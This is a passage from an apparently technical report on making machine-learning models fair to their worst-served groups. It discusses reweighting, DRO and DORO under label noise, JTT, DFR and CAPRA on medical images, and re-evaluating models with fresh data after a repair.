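When group membership is not recorded, the reweighting method can help a group only if the other data reveal who is in it. A simple model predicted race with 90% accuracy in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS, where reweighting did not help.

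Lahoti and colleagues got their best results with a linear adversary, which scores cases by adding up separate effects. This limits it on intersectional problems. In the earlier example of document summaries, no sum of separate effects can rank all four high-error combinations above the other four. A more flexible adversary could, but would be more likely to fit noise.

### Wrong labels

If a case is mislabeled, a good model will have a high loss on it, and worst-case training will push the model toward the wrong answer. Zhai, Dan and colleagues demonstrated this in *DORO* (2021) with a small neural network and 5,049 COMPAS training cases. Under DRO, accuracy was lower than with average-loss training and fluctuated during training. They then removed the 200 cases with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. DRO became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20%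 of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated again, while average-loss training was barely affected. Zhai and colleagues note that *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* had also reported experiments in which DRO was less accurate than average-loss training.

Their remedy, DORO, ignores a set share of the highest losses in each batch of training cases and applies DRO to the rest. They report that this made DRO more accurate and more stable on COMPAS and on collections of face photographs and online comments. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's theoretical guarantee rests on unconventional assumptions, because it assumes limits on how extreme the losses can be, whereas such guarantees normally assume limits on the data themselves.

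A more serious problem with DORO is that it could discard the people this report is about. If 3% of the labels are wrong and the model also fails a group that makes up 2% of the data, ignoring the highest 5% of losses could remove the whole group along with the wrong labels. Zhai and colleagues measured the worst case on COMPAS over only four broad groups (white people, others, men and women), which would not reveal whether a smaller group had been discarded. Marginal DRO and adversarial reweighting are safer because they discount isolated errors and keep those that similar people share. They can't help if the wrong labels are concentrated in one group, so it is worth having an expert recheck a sample of the worst-served cases before retraining.

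### Networks that fit every training case

A large neural network can fit every training case almost perfectly, including those from the groups it will fail later. All the training losses are then close to zero, and so is any weighted average of them, which leaves worst-case training nothing to work on. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) develops this objection mathematically. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is the technical name for average-loss training.)

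Some methods improve a model for the groups it fails by training it in two stages. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains the network briefly, records which cases it still gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on data balanced between groups. This works better with cases the network has not already fitted, because it still makes errors on them that retraining can correct. But DFR needs group labels for those cases.

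### Training without group labels in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods need fewer group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports a method that uses none in training or validation. The method was competitive with DFR and outperformed it on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs.

Comparisons can still overstate how well methods work without group labels. Training produces many versions of a model, and developers must choose one. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose every method's final version by its accuracy on the worst labeled group, even for methods trained without group labels. A developer with no group labels could not choose a model this way. *ProME* (2026) addresses this selection problem by forming its own groups and ranking candidate models after repairing their final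 classifiers.

CAPRA, the method in *Beyond Metadata*, takes a middle course for medical images. It predicts attributes such as age band and picture quality from the image itself, and uses a small labeled set to correct the predicted probabilities. Other training methods can then use those probabilities in place of recorded groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst group before and after adding CAPRA:

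| Training method | Eye photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, with estimated groups | 51.5% → 69.9% | 20.5% → 33.2% | 48.1% → 61.4% |
| JTT | 60.3% → 73.2% | 27.6% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 66.9% |
| DFR | 65.7% → 70.4% | 26.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% |
| DPE (several classifiers combined) | 66.9% → 79.0% | 39.1% → 49.4% | 69.6% → 71.5% |
| GSR (last layer retrained with weights) | 61.0% → 64.4% | 34.1% → 41.1% | 66.2% → 68.3% |

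CAPRA improved 14 of the 15 results, but DFR without CAPRA gave the best result for chest X-rays. Adding CAPRA to DFR also cut balanced accuracy on chest X-rays from 89.5% to 81.0%. For skin lesions, where the model had to choose among seven diagnoses, even the best combination misclassified about half of the worst group.

CAPRA also handles one attribute at a time, because too few labeled cases would fall into each combination. Results could therefore stay poor for a group such as older women with low-quality pictures, even if CAPRA improved them for older people, for women and for low-quality pictures separately.

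### Repeating the search

After any repair, the evaluator should repeat the whole search, not just retest the group that prompted the repair. Suppose retraining lowers that group's error rate from 30% to 18% but raises another group's from 20% to 24%. Retesting only the first group would show a 12-point improvement, but the error rate of the worst-served group has fallen by only 6 points, and the second group is now the worst served.

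The search needs fresh cases because the developer has already used the old ones to find the group, and perhaps to choose the repair. To check whether W_α has fallen, the developer can run the search for both the old and new models on these fresh cases, with the same attributes, loss and minimum group size.

A repair can also stop working when the makeup of a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this with pictures of birds by changing the mix of species within the smallest group. Most existing methods became notably less accurate on their worst group. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest repeating the search as new data arrive from hospitals that use the model, since some groups may have been absent or too small to detect at first.

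However, if the people the model served worst have stopped using it, W_α measured on current users could fall without any improvement in the model. The evaluator should draw the fresh cases from everyone the model is meant to serve, including people who have left.
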